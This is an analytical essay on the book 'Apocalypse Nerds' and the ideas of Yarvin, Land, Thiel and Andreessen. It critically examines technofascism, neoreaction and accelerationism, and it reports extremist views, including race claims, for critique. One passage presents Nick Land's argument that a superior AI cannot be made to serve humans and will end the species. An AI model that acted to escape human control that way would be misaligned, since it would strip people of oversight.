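# Nastasia Hadjadji on accelerationism, neoreaction and Silicon Valley's reactionary thinkers

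## What is "Apocalypse Nerds", and what does it mean by technofascism?

*Apocalypse Nerds* is a French essay about the political ideas of a group of Silicon Valley investors and writers, and the influence of those ideas on Donald Trump's second administration. The journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet wrote it, and Éditions Divergences published it in September 2025 with the subtitle *Comment les techno-fascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the technofascists took power"). It covers, among others, Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who would replace elected government with a monarch who governs like a chief executive. Hadjadji and Tesquet argue that such men have supplied the ideas for a new form of fascism, which they call technofascism.

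Hadjadji and Tesquet did not coin the word "technofascism". Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, recounts that it caught on quickly once the Silicon Valley elite and the new administration had converged. Café-Librairie Michèle Firk (2025), a bookshop near Paris that hosted the pair in October 2025, credited them in *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* with trying to theorise a term that people often invoke but rarely define. It also noted their backgrounds. Tesquet works on the investigations desk of the magazine *Télérama* and has reported on surveillance technology for years. Hadjadji specialises in the political economy of the digital industry and had already written *No Crypto* (2023), an attack on cryptocurrencies. The difference shows in a long joint interview of January 2026, *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026). They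 mostly agree, but Tesquet keeps returning to Palantir and the history of ideas, while Hadjadji calls her reading "more Marxist" and wants to talk about who profits.

### The title

Hadjadji traces the title to Thiel's article "A time for truth and reconciliation", which the *Financial Times* published on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump's inauguration. Thiel uses "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of "unveiling" and writes that Trump's return "augurs the apokálypsis of the ancien regime's secrets" (quoted in John Ganz's newsletter, Unpopular Front). As The Irish Times (2025) summarises his argument, the old regime had stood in the way of technology and the internet and had kept the public from full knowledge. Thiel wanted the new government to declassify files piece by piece.

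In Hadjadji's reading, Thiel wants to give the world the tools for a revelation, which could lead to an antidemocratic order whose beginnings he already finances. The passages Ganz quotes support the part about revelation, since Thiel writes in them about government secrets. He also proposes reconciliation, though Ganz hears a threat underneath. But the passages don't describe a new order, so that part of Hadjadji's reading is an inference that depends on evidence from the rest of Thiel's career.

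Hadjadji says the title is also a nod to the film *Apocalypse Now* and to the "horsemen of the apocalypse", her phrase for the entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues in the book. Tesquet gives the "etymological" meaning of apocalypse as the interval between time and its end, which he compares to venture capital, but the Greek word doesn't mean that.

### Technofascism

In the interview, Tesquet defines technofascism as the meeting of an authoritarian libertarianism with a fascistic exercise of power. Libertarianism is the American doctrine that the market can organise society better than political institutions can. Businessmen have professed it for decades without anyone calling them fascists. In Tesquet's view, it changes in nature when a radicalised version joins up with a Trump administration that borrows more and more openly from the practices and imagery of historical fascism.

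The meeting produces a way of governing more than a creed. Café-Librairie Michèle Firk summarises the book's thesis as "a set of techniques of government" and explains it in terms of where people think power lies. Someone who thinks power lies in norms will fight over laws and courts. The technofascists think it lies in digital infrastructure, so whoever builds and runs the systems governs. The bookshop quotes the book's term for where this leads, "sovereignty-as-a-service", meaning rule as a kind of software product, detached from any territory or popular consent, which its owners can run wherever conditions allow.

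Others use the word more loosely. Ugo Palheta, introducing Hadjadji and Tesquet in the Spectre podcast episode *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?*, called technofascism at once an ideological constellation, a fraction of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism. Each of these descriptions would need its own kind of evidence. Texts and reading lists can establish a shared ideology, but establishing a technique of government requires contracts, software and decisions. Hadjadji and Tesquet draw on both kinds of evidence, and support for one claim does not automatically count as support for the other.

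Hadjadji says fascism "is not only a regime, it is a process", one that can start again in hybrid or mutant forms when circumstances favour it. She counts technofascism as one such form and "carbofascism" as another, which she describes as the drive to pump all the oil and gas there is, whatever the damage, on the assumption that technology will fix the problems later. In her description, technofascism is distinct because it turns technological modernity against political modernity, meaning the nation-state, deliberation and liberal democracy. She says technofascists first call democracy inefficient because it deliberates slowly, looks for compromise and puts representatives between the people and the decision. They then call it "dysgenic", a form that weakens the stock and belongs to the past.

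Hadjadji treats fascism as a process so that she can use the word before a fascist regime exists. But a process has no obvious threshold, and she does not say in the interview how far a government must go before the word applies, or what would show that it had moved away from fascism.

Hadjadji sums up the technofascists' strategy as "A state is not overthrown, it is hollowed out". They work from inside to weaken the state, break sovereignty into smaller pieces and make the pieces compete, as city-states and newly created countries would. They want to keep only the old state's repressive apparatus, which they will automate and privatise. Hadjadji explains this through Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt's recipe was a strong state and a healthy economy; she says the technofascists keep the strong state, meaning the army and the police function, and throw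 out redistribution. The most obvious objection to the name "technofascism" is that Mussolini and Hitler exalted the state, while the people in *Apocalypse Nerds* would like to see most of it gone. Hadjadji's best answer is, in effect, that they would keep the part that uses force.

Tesquet's example is Palantir. He says the company grew out of the view, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that American intelligence had failed and a private firm could fill the gap. He sees its work for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, as technofascist architecture in the full sense, because choosing targets, identifying threats and making operational decisions all pass to algorithmic infrastructure that a company owns. It is also difficult for clients to leave Palantir. Tesquet says that when New York's police fell out with the company, it could let them cancel because it would take its formula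 away and leave them with data they could no longer exploit.

Public bodies often become dependent on suppliers, and most of those contracts have nothing to do with fascism. Tesquet bases the stronger claim on Schmitt again, who held that sovereignty was the capacity to designate the enemy. On that theory, a company whose product constantly designates enemies has acquired the essential part of the state. A reader who rejects the theory can still accept the facts about dependence and find them worrying, but needs another reason to call them fascist.

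### The defence of the word

One of the interviewers, Henri Verdier, told the authors that he meets people who have not opened the book because the word "fascism" on the cover makes them expect a militant tract. Hadjadji answered that France tends to reserve the category for historians, as if nobody else had the standing to use it. She objected equally to the idea that fascism is confined to the twentieth century and that none of the forces behind it could become active again. The philosopher Alberto Toscano also defends using the category today in Contretemps' *Contre le fascisme tardif*.

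Her argument does away with the demand for credentials, but it doesn't settle whether the category fits this case. Even some writers who are willing to use the word have doubts. In *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, Chatonsky thinks the term's very success shows how little it explains. Regnauld (2026), who cites the book in *La sommation technologique*, warns that tech is not a single ideological bloc.

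Tesquet takes more seriously the question of whether the word "fascism" fits. He agrees with Hadjadji that leaving fascism to historians turns it into an inert object, but he thinks debate over the word is healthy, and he concedes that nobody in the Trump administration claims the Nazi or fascist inheritance. So he looks for invariants, features of fascism that persist without the uniforms and slogans. He takes the main one from Roger Griffin, a British historian of fascism, who named it palingenesis. Tesquet summarises it as the idea that a political or national body can come back to life through purification. He finds it in parts of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body through technology, and in the most reactionary parts of the religious right.

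The religious right fits the pattern Tesquet describes more easily than transhumanists do. A believer who wants to purge a decadent nation so that it can live again fits it exactly. A transhumanist who wants to upload a brain or postpone death also wants renewal, but of a person or perhaps the species, which need not involve a nation or a purge. Hadjadji gives a better example in Trump's promise to restore America, with its long list of enemies from immigrants to the "radical left". But that example ties the palingenesis to Trumpism, with technology investors as its allies.

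### The other Silicon Valley

Hadjadji thinks the alliance behind technofascism has a long history and is more than an arrangement of convenience from 2024. She says she and Tesquet wanted to dispel the image of Silicon Valley as uniformly progressive, the home of the 1990s web with its promises of equality and knowledge for all. She argues that reactionary thought had always existed alongside the technology business, and that the two had at times joined forces. She credits other researchers' work, including Sylvie Laurent's *La Contre-révolution californienne* (2025), which covers figures such as George Gilder, a prophet of the digital revolution who, in Hadjadji's summary, thought women belonged in the kitchen.

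Hadjadji came to the subject through cryptocurrency. Andreessen, Thiel and Elon Musk all took part in the crypto boom, and when she researched its origins for *No Crypto*, she found what she calls anarchists "very far to the right", who were relaxed about drugs and morals, hostile to any regulation of the economy, and convinced that the market should run society.

In the published interview, Hadjadji mistakenly attributes these views to the "cyberpunks", who she says were building California's cybernetic counterculture from the end of the 1960s. Cyberpunk is a genre of science fiction from the 1980s. The movement behind cryptocurrency was the cypherpunks, a 1990s group who wanted to use encryption to protect private life from the state. The French think tank Institut Sapiens (2018) calls Bitcoin their heir. The wrong name could easily be a slip by her or the transcriber, but the wrong decade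 is harder to explain that way, and it is odd because her own book has the order of events right.

According to Hadjadji's *No Crypto*, as relayed in Haupterl's review *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*, the cypherpunks inherited the American counterculture and drew closer to libertarian circles only from the late 1980s. One turning point was a cypherpunk's speech to a libertarian gathering in 1987. The movement's mailing list, started in 1992, included Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, and Andreessen, whose firm became the crypto industry's great financier. The cypherpunks at first shared a fear of Big Brother, but contact with the libertarians turned their concern for privacy into a crusade against states and central banks. Several attempts at digital money failed before Bitcoin appeared in October 2008, during the banking crisis. Hadjadji writes that "decentralisation" eventually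 became a code word for a world in which deregulated markets organise collective life.

The interview presents right-wing Silicon Valley as an old tradition that the hippie image concealed, whereas the earlier book traces a movement that changed over some years under the influence of particular people. The book supports its account with dates and names, and that account allows for other outcomes. The MIT Press Reader's *Of Crypto and Anarchism*, an interview with the artist Rhea Myers, describes one such outcome. The cypherpunks wanted private communication and got it, which Myers counts as a gain for society. Haupterl complains that even *No Crypto* sometimes treats cryptocurrency's origins as determining what it becomes. He points to Argentina, where people buy cryptocurrency to protect their savings from inflation and where a community currency, the MonedaPAR, runs on a blockchain (the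 kind of shared public ledger behind Bitcoin) with no speculative market. The same complaint may apply to *Apocalypse Nerds*, which is also a genealogy.

The libertarianism in question is paleolibertarianism, which Hadjadji describes as libertarian about the economy and conservative about society. A traditional libertarian would defend prostitution or buying drugs because individuals are sovereign over their own lives, but a paleolibertarian would not. In Tesquet's account, American libertarians were a marginal force and needed allies, so in the 1980s and 1990s they moved towards the paleoconservatives, on the right of the Republican Party. They kept their faith in the spontaneous order of the market and added a hierarchical, even segregationist, view of society. The movement left the think tanks of Washington and settled in the South, around the Mises Institute in Alabama.

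Tesquet's main example is Hans-Hermann Hoppe and his book *Democracy: The God That Failed*, from the early 2000s. Hoppe argues that a king has a reason to preserve his country's value because he owns it and will pass it on, while an elected politician is a temporary caretaker with every incentive to spend. Hoppe considers monarchy only the lesser evil, and his ideal is a society of private owners with no state. Tesquet describes the argument more simply, as a plea for a return to monarchical power. He also stresses Hoppe's view that a libertarian society must physically exclude people with "alternative" ways of life, among whom Tesquet lists welfare recipients, environmentalists, communists and homosexuals. Hoppe reconciles this exclusion with liberty by arguing that owners who form a community by contract may refuse whomever they like.

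The connection between Hoppe and the technology industry is less direct than Tesquet suggests. He argues that libertarianism was already the dominant politics of the tech elite, and that when the paleolibertarians became the centre of gravity of American libertarianism, they "almost mechanically" became that of the tech elite's politics too. But a founder can want lower taxes and fewer regulators without supporting Hoppe's expulsions, just as not every socialist of the 1930s followed Moscow. Tesquet needs to identify people who read Hoppe and carried his ideas into Silicon Valley, and he names only one, Curtis Yarvin.

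## What do Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin argue, and how does the book read them?

Curtis Yarvin, whom Tesquet presents as the link between Hoppe and Silicon Valley, is an American programmer who began the blog *Unqualified Reservations* in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. The blog became the founding text of neoreaction, or NRx, an anti-democratic movement that developed on blogs. Yarvin gave up libertarianism on practical grounds, complaining that libertarians can't describe a world in which they win and stay winning, because the state always tends to grow back. Nick Land, the British philosopher who is the movement's other main thinker, quotes this complaint in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). Yarvin concluded that nobody can abolish sovereign power or restrain it with a constitution, so the useful question is who should own it. This separates him from Hoppe, whose ideal society has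 no state.

### The Cathedral

Yarvin calls the power he thinks really governs America "the Cathedral". In *OL9* (2008), a chapter of his open letter to progressives on Unqualified Reservations, he defines "the Cathedral proper" as the press and the universities, and describes officials as their allies. His later definition, quoted in Daily Kos's *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022), is "journalism plus academia". Summaries often broaden the term to include civil servants, as Boussac does in *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, a review of Arnaud Miranda's book on neoreaction.

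Yarvin therefore has to explain how institutions outside the state can run it. He says an official fighting for a policy is more likely to win with a recognised professor on his side, and gives the example of a historian whose centre worked with the Environmental Protection Agency. He adds that officials leak to reporters, who depend on them for stories, and that both gain power that no voter gave them. In his view, nobody needs to coordinate this because everyone involved shares a religion. He thinks progressivism is mainstream American Protestantism with God removed, which would mean that the United States has an established church in breach of its constitution.

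Professors who advise agencies and officials who leak have some influence, but they are far from ruling. In *The Darkness Before the Right*, MacDougald grants that the left may dominate humanities departments and the prestige press, but points out that top tax rates, chief executives' pay and union membership have not moved as they would if the left controlled policy.

Yarvin concedes that perhaps 99.9% of what the official institutions teach is true. His main example of what they get wrong concerns race. He says the Cathedral has staked everything on the belief that all populations are equally intelligent, and that refuting this belief would defeat the Cathedral. He starts from an interview in which the geneticist James Watson says "we don't know" about differences in intelligence between populations. Within a few paragraphs, Yarvin treats the existence of these differences as obvious, which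 Watson's statement can't support. Readers who encounter the Cathedral as a theory of media bias may not realise how much of the original argument depends on this step.

The chapter then discusses how to get rid of the Cathedral. Yarvin first considers a "soft reset", which would separate education from the state as the First Amendment separates church from state. The government would sell the public schools and send the money to parents, stop funding universities, forbid job applicants to mention their degrees, and sack officials who talked to reporters without permission. He thinks this would fail because the friendships between professors and officials would survive and, in a democracy, whoever shapes opinion rules, so a new Cathedral would form. He also argues that a soft reset would take dictatorial power to carry out, and that a government with that much power might as well go further.

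Yarvin therefore proposes a "hard reset", which means "unconditional replacement of all government employees" and some form of government after democracy. The new regime would also nationalise the press, universities, foundations and charities, solely to retire their staff and sell their assets. Former *New York Times* journalists could start another paper, but not under that name. Yarvin's favourite precedent is Henry VIII's dissolution of the monasteries.

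He ends by remarking that this obviously can't be done, and the home page of Moldbug's *Unqualified Reservations* carries a warning not to take everything he writes literally. The irony makes it hard to know what he would do if given the chance. But the argument isn't a joke, since he sets out and defends each step from the soft reset to the hard one.

### The state as a company

Yarvin calls his replacement for democracy "neocameralism", after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia. In the definition that Land quotes, "a state is a business which owns a country". The business divides its ownership into tradable shares, each with one vote and a claim on a fraction of the profit. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Naked Capitalism's *Charter Cities Attempting to Create a Libertarian Paradise* (2025) quotes a description of the scheme as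 "a refinement of royalism". The ruler is a monarch to the residents, who can't remove him, but an employee to the board, which can.

Yarvin sees a state's residents as its customers. He reasons that a well-run state makes money, so its owners will want safe streets and contented taxpayers. He cites Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai as the nearest modern examples. In his view they lack only political freedom, which he considers "unimportant by definition when government is stable and effective". This assumes what he needs to prove, because people want political freedom largely for times when government stops being stable or effective, or is effective at something they dread.

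His main protection against a bad owner is competition. In *Patchwork* (2008), written as Moldbug, he imagines the world divided into many small sovereign companies, or "patches", whose residents can leave for a better one. Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009) compares Yarvin's scheme with another proposal for shareholder governments and reports the economist Pete Leeson's objection that a monopoly owner makes the most money by extorting his tenants, whatever their contracts say. The reply in the post is that a hotel also has some monopoly power over its guests, but loses much of it because they can leave.

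The hotel comparison makes a resident's position look better than it would be. A hotel guest has a home to return to and can take a complaint to court. Someone leaving a patch would have to sell a house, find work and persuade another patch's owner to let him in, while the sovereign he was leaving controlled the border. People with money and rare skills could credibly threaten to leave, but people no other owner wanted could not, and they would have no vote either.

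Similarly, if nobody can make a sovereign do anything, as Yarvin holds, the shareholders can't make their chief executive obey. Yarvin saw this problem and proposed cryptographic locks, so that the state's weapons would work only with codes that the executive didn't control alone. The locks may not be workable, but they show that the early Yarvin worried about tyrants. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* complains that since about 2015 he has used the prestige of this careful design to reassure people about Trump, who has adopted none of it.

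### Private countries

The patchwork clearly resembles the Network State, entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's proposal that a community should form online, acquire territory and eventually become a country. It also resembles the "Freedom Cities" that Trump proposed in 2023. As Durand Folco describes them, private developers would win federal land in a competition and build futuristic cities on it.

Hadjadji combines the two. In her interview with Tesquet, she describes the Network State agenda as setting up "laboratories of private sovereignty", and says its backers see opportunities in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and in a possible annexation of Greenland. In her account, they would take land and resources for data centres, mining and Freedom Cities. Trump's 2023 Freedom Cities proposal concerned only land inside the United States, so she is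 extending it considerably. Private forms of rule would join the competition between states that she says the technofascists want, and a kind of natural selection would favour the sturdiest.

That is close to Yarvin's argument. Hadjadji adds that a company may choose its customers, which his talk of customers tends to obscure. When she and Tesquet discussed one of the company-states in their book, which selects "citizens" partly on an "aesthetic" criterion, she called this a form of racism but said the real criterion was capital, because the founders wanted to attract a financial aristocracy. In a patchwork, then, people can use their freedom to leave only if another state will admit them.

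The resemblance is weaker evidence of where these projects come from. Craib (2025) traces a separate line of descent through the charter cities that the economist Paul Romer proposed in 2008. As Craib describes them, a host country hands land to an international oversight board, and residents sign a contract containing the laws. They can opt in or out, but there are no elections. The Econlib post mentions in passing that Yarvin was annoyed with Romer, so people at the time could distinguish the two proposals, which a later reader might confuse.

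Durand Folco's best example of a patch is Starbase, Texas, a settlement of about 300 people, most of them employees of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It became a municipality in May 2025 after its residents voted for it. Durand Folco reasonably calls it a fief, but it also differs from a sovereign corporation, because it gets its powers from an election held under Texas law. It is closer to the American company towns of the past, which were founded without any neoreactionary theory.

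### Land's machine

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In his early work, he took from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari the idea that capitalism's own logic, pushed further, would transform society more thoroughly than resistance to it would. This idea is the origin of accelerationism, the view that we should speed up the technological and economic forces of capitalism. Land mixed it with cybernetics and science fiction, and by the mid-1990s his texts hardly looked like philosophy. In "Meltdown", which Hui (2017) quotes in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, he predicts that Asian growth and automated trade will wreck the old world order and cause "Euro-American neo-mercantilist panic reactions".

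MacDougald's reconstruction makes the underlying argument easier to follow. A firm that declines to build a better machine loses to one that builds it, and the same goes for states, so technology advances whether or not anybody wants the result. Better machines then help people make still better machines, and the loop runs faster until intelligence no longer needs human beings. Land expects this to end the human species. He ridicules the hope that people could program a far superior intelligence to serve them, since humans so often defy the drives evolution gave them. He also thinks nobody can forbid such an intelligence, and he compares the attempt to the Church's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians.

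After leaving Warwick, Land moved to Shanghai, and in 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a series of essays that combines this vision with Yarvin's attack on democracy. Much of its case extends Hoppe's argument about elected caretakers. Land adds that whatever a politician leaves unspent passes to opponents, who will use it against him. Voters reward the spending, which erodes the habits of saving and foresight that civilisation depends on. No party can win by promising less, so elections can't reverse the process. Land contrasts "voice", the democratic right to a say, with "exit", the right to go elsewhere, and summarises Yarvin's company-state as "No voice, free exit."

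Land also redefines the Cathedral. MacDougald quotes him defining it by its "emergent function as the cancellation of capitalism", so any obstacle to the market counts as part of it, including welfare states. This makes his definition much harder to test than Yarvin's. Yarvin described particular institutions, and a critic can check whether they have the power he attributes to them.

More fundamentally, it hardly matters whether democracy survives if competition makes the outcome inevitable. But if democracy can prevent that outcome, people still have a choice, and Land needs to give them a reason to choose their own extinction. MacDougald reads him as arguing that capitalism is hard to restrain for long because money moves faster than parliaments deliberate. On that reading, democracy would only delay the outcome, which is a poor reason to call democracy "doom itself".

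### The left-wing version

Land's readers disagreed about what to take from his work. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism. They agreed that the left should stop fearing technology, but thought Land had confused speed with progress. They argued that capitalism moves fast within its own limits and wastes most of what its machines could do, so the left should take over the machinery and use automation and planning to get beyond capitalism. They dismissed much existing left politics as "folk politics" because of its attachment to the local and the small.

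Noys, who coined the movement's name as a critic, reports in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that the left version has mostly faded while the right version persists among violent extremists and, as effective accelerationism, in corporate circles. He thinks the left accelerationists simply reversed the left's technophobia, without a serious account of who controls the machines.

Hadjadji's view is close to his. When Henri Verdier asked, laughing, whether left accelerationism might be the answer to technofascism, she said she had read some of the writings and was very sceptical. But she agreed with their claim that the left's historical ability to imagine utopias had been captured. She said the dominant utopias are now technological and capitalist, and are fairly compatible with fascism. She had earlier rejected some Marxists' belief that technology could emancipate people, calling it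 obsolete and mistaken.

So Hadjadji accepts the left accelerationists' diagnosis but rejects most of their proposed solution. Yet when the conversation turned to what the left should offer, she asked for a definition of post-capitalism and a concrete route to it, which is more or less what Srnicek and Williams had set out to provide. She would presumably give technology a smaller role, though she doesn't say what would replace it.

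### Heirs of the counter-Enlightenment?

*Apocalypse Nerds* traces its subjects' ideas back to the counter-Enlightenment, the thinkers who attacked the Enlightenment's belief in reason and equality, above all after the French Revolution. The best known, Joseph de Maistre, saw the Revolution as divine punishment and defended monarchy and Church. Verdier asked whether this tradition had really been passed down over two centuries or was in the book "for intellectual beauty". Hadjadji answered, giving Thiel as her example, that these men really are "anti-Enlightenment" and belong to the European tradition that began in reaction to 1789.

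Tesquet says Yarvin openly claims the counter-revolutionary inheritance "through the concept of Dark Enlightenment", which Tesquet calls the American version of the anti-Enlightenment that the historian Zeev Sternhell described. He argues that European reactionary thought spread to America, changed under other influences, and is now returning to Europe. He adds that the only public figures Yarvin met on a visit to Paris were the far-right politician Éric Zemmour and Renaud Camus, who devised the "great replacement" theory.

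But the phrase is Land's. The *New Yorker* profile that Kritik Bakış republished as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* credits him with giving the movement its "catchy name" five years after Yarvin began blogging. When Land introduces the idea, he calls it "recognizably Hobbesian" and traces it from Thomas Hobbes to Hoppe. Hobbes wrote more than a century before the Revolution and derived the sovereign's authority from a contract among individuals, the sort of reasoning de Maistre detested.

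Other parts of Yarvin's work support Tesquet's reading better. Yarvin jokes about restoring the Stuarts and reveres Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian enemy of democracy, who is one of the thinkers in Sternhell's study. But his home page describes reaction as the union of pre-democratic thought with "the modern engineering mentality", and that mentality fits the genealogy badly. Sternhell's thinkers defended inherited communities against people who, like Yarvin, wanted to redesign society from first principles. Yarvin's redesign also turns society's members into customers. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, argues that this mixture of anti-democratic theory and a computational view of society is what makes Yarvin new.

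Hui complicates the label further by pointing out that Frederick the Great, Yarvin's model ruler, rejected the divine right of kings and sheltered Voltaire. He adds that the Enlightenment was not committed to democracy from the start, and he places Edmund Burke among its moderates, whereas Tesquet lists Burke with the counter-revolutionaries. If Hui is right, Yarvin is still an enemy of democracy, but he has taken one side of an old quarrel within the Enlightenment, and de Maistre is a less useful guide to his thought.

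There is very little evidence of what Hadjadji thinks of Land. He does not come up in the main conversation with Verdier, and AUBP's *Philo aux Bains* (2025), an announcement for a talk about the book, lists the book's visionaries as Musk, Thiel, Vance and Yarvin. The omission matters if the account is meant to explain neoreaction and not only Yarvin. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, Hui (2025) credits Land with giving the movement a philosophical depth that the others couldn't.

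Land also fits the technofascist portrait least well. Yarvin wants secure and effective government, with a known person in charge. Land borrows the same company-state to stop voters from halting acceleration. For Yarvin, competition between the small states of the patchwork makes their owners govern well. On Land's principles, it would also mean that no owner could risk halting the development of artificial intelligence, because a neighbour would carry on. Durand Folco says Land wants acceleration to secure the rule of a technological oligarchy. Land's politics may well suit such an oligarchy for a while, but the process he describes does not depend on oligarchs any more than on anyone else.

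## What do Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists add?

Like Yarvin and Land, Thiel and Andreessen have theories, but they also have the money to act on them. Both investors have published their beliefs, so readers can check the portrait in *Apocalypse Nerds* against the investors' own words.

### Thiel's escape from politics

Thiel set out his politics in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's online magazine. Its best-remembered sentence is "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." When Jean-Louis Missika and Verdier interviewed Hadjadji and Tesquet, Missika recalled it as "democracy is the enemy of freedom", and nobody corrected him.

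In 2009 Thiel wanted to get away from democracy, not defeat it. He writes that years of arguing for free markets had achieved little because capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd", and that governments had answered a financial crisis caused by debt with more debt and more government. He thinks the trend began in the 1920s, and says that since then the growing number of welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, "two constituencies that are notoriously tough for libertarians", have made capitalist democracy a contradiction in terms.

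Thiel therefore wants "an escape from politics in all its forms" and names three places to look for it. The first is the internet, where PayPal had set out to create a currency beyond any government's control. The second is outer space, though he doesn't expect much there before the second half of the century. The third is the sea, and he was backing the activist Patri Friedman's plan for floating settlements. When readers objected to the remark about women, he replied that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

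Hadjadji has good reason to count Thiel among democracy's opponents, since he has a low opinion of voters, whom he calls the "unthinking demos". He famously claims that democracy is incompatible with freedom, but he shows only that libertarians lose elections. That supports his claim only if freedom means libertarian policy, and a voter who wants public health insurance may think it makes her freer.

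Thiel also disagrees with Land about technology. In Land's account, nobody's choice makes much difference. Thiel warns against the "technological utopianism" of believing that technology has a will of its own and will guarantee a freer future. He describes a "deadly race between politics and technology" that one person's work might decide, which leaves investors and founders a great deal to do.

### Girard, Schmitt and the Antichrist

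Hadjadji thinks Thiel looks down on American philosophy, and she and Tesquet say he quotes only Europeans. That isn't true of his 2009 essay, which refers to the American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein but not to René Girard or Carl Schmitt, the two Europeans who matter most to Hadjadji and Tesquet's reading of him.

Girard, a French theorist, was Thiel's mentor at Stanford. He held that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they end up wanting the same things and fighting over them. Communities then restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. Girard thought the Gospels had exposed this process by showing that the victim was innocent, which left modern societies without their old way of containing violence. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that Schmitt's ideas reached Thiel through the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver. The *katechon* is the mysterious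 restrainer who holds back the Antichrist in one of Paul's letters, and Schmitt turned this figure into a political idea.

Tesquet says that whatever Thiel reads, the result is always "René Girard reread by Carl Schmitt", with an obsession about friends and enemies. But the two thinkers conflict, because a follower of Girard ought to suspect that any enemy Schmitt's sovereign names is a scapegoat. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the causal link between Girard and Thiel's right-wing politics unconvincing. Tesquet's description is close to that view, since the obsession with friends and enemies comes mainly from Schmitt.

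Thiel developed his religious ideas in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) summarised them from recordings reviewed by the *Washington Post*. In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist unites humanity under one rule before the end of the world. Thiel thinks people frightened of nuclear war, environmental collapse or runaway AI will accept such a ruler if he promises them safety. He said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but today would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

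In the second lecture, Thiel named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science" (quoted in Reason, 2025). They were the climate activist Greta Thunberg; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that the legionnaires unwittingly build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need.

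In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Thiel argued that people should take AI's apocalyptic potential seriously, but he fears world government more. There is a reasonable worry behind this, because an authority able to stop dangerous computing everywhere would need surveillance everywhere. His fear also follows from his 2009 essay, since a world state would leave nowhere to escape to.

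But a treaty on one technology is very different from a world government that stops all science. States have banned chemical weapons and most nuclear tests without giving up their sovereignty. Thiel also overlooks the danger of surveillance technology from Palantir, the company he co-founded. Reason mentions that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist could use this technology, and it would certainly be more useful than Thunberg's activism to a tyrant who wanted to watch everyone.

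Thiel has since made the argument in two essays, written with Sam Wolfe, for *First Things*, a journal of conservative religious thought. They draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist is a humanitarian who brings peace. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces a passage on how Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, alluded to the same story in a 1988 lecture in New York. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere but notes that the villain looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. He also objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss whether a particular regulation is any good.

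Hadjadji goes further and calls the ideology a veil. She thinks Thiel's biblical language draws attention away from a strategy of financial conquest led by Palantir. She adds that people who want to justify enormous inequality end up appealing to God, as the old aristocracy did. Thiel does have interests to protect, but if that were his only aim, he could have argued that regulation is expensive. He also first gave these lectures behind closed doors, which is an odd way to distract the public, and he repeated them near the Vatican, where they drew objections from the Church.

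### Palantir as a theory of the state

The technologies Thiel praised in 2009 did not include Palantir, though the company already existed, and its work for the state hardly helps anyone escape the state. Tesquet explains this by saying that "Palantir is a theory of the state". He has come to believe that the founders see the company as a model of what the state should become, largely automated and not slowed by deliberation.

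Tesquet cites a Reddit exchange in which someone asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, and Thiel answered that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. This was an obvious joke, since the CIA's investment fund had helped finance the company, but Tesquet takes it as a sign that Thiel really regards Palantir as the larger entity. He also thinks the name of a Palantir product, Ontology, reveals an ambition to rewrite the world in a proprietary language, though programmers have used "ontology" for decades to mean a formal description of the things in a database and how they relate.

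Hadjadji points to better evidence in *The Authoritarian Stack*, a project by the Italian researcher Francesca Bria. In Hadjadji's summary, Bria traces how separate sources of information are merging into systems that could give an administration total knowledge of its population, beginning with security and defence. Hadjadji would call this the "technofascist stack".

Research of this kind could test Tesquet's theory if it established who makes the decisions. If immigration officials choose whom to pursue and the software finds those people faster, the government has bought a powerful and perhaps frightening tool. Tesquet is much closer to the truth if officials merely approve whatever the software puts at the top of a list. He reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, supports Trump's tougher immigration policy, but that support doesn't show that Palantir has replaced the government.

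Verdier reminded the pair of an earlier suggestion to read these investors' portfolios as political manifestos. Tesquet said this applied to Thiel more than anyone, and he counted the politicians Thiel has funded as part of the portfolio. He thought the Antichrist lectures distracted people from Thiel's recent investment in uranium enrichment, which he connected with AI's demand for electricity and a fantasy of endless growth. He also said the Thiel Fellowship, which gives students $100,000 to leave university and start a company, makes the start-up the place where politics happens.

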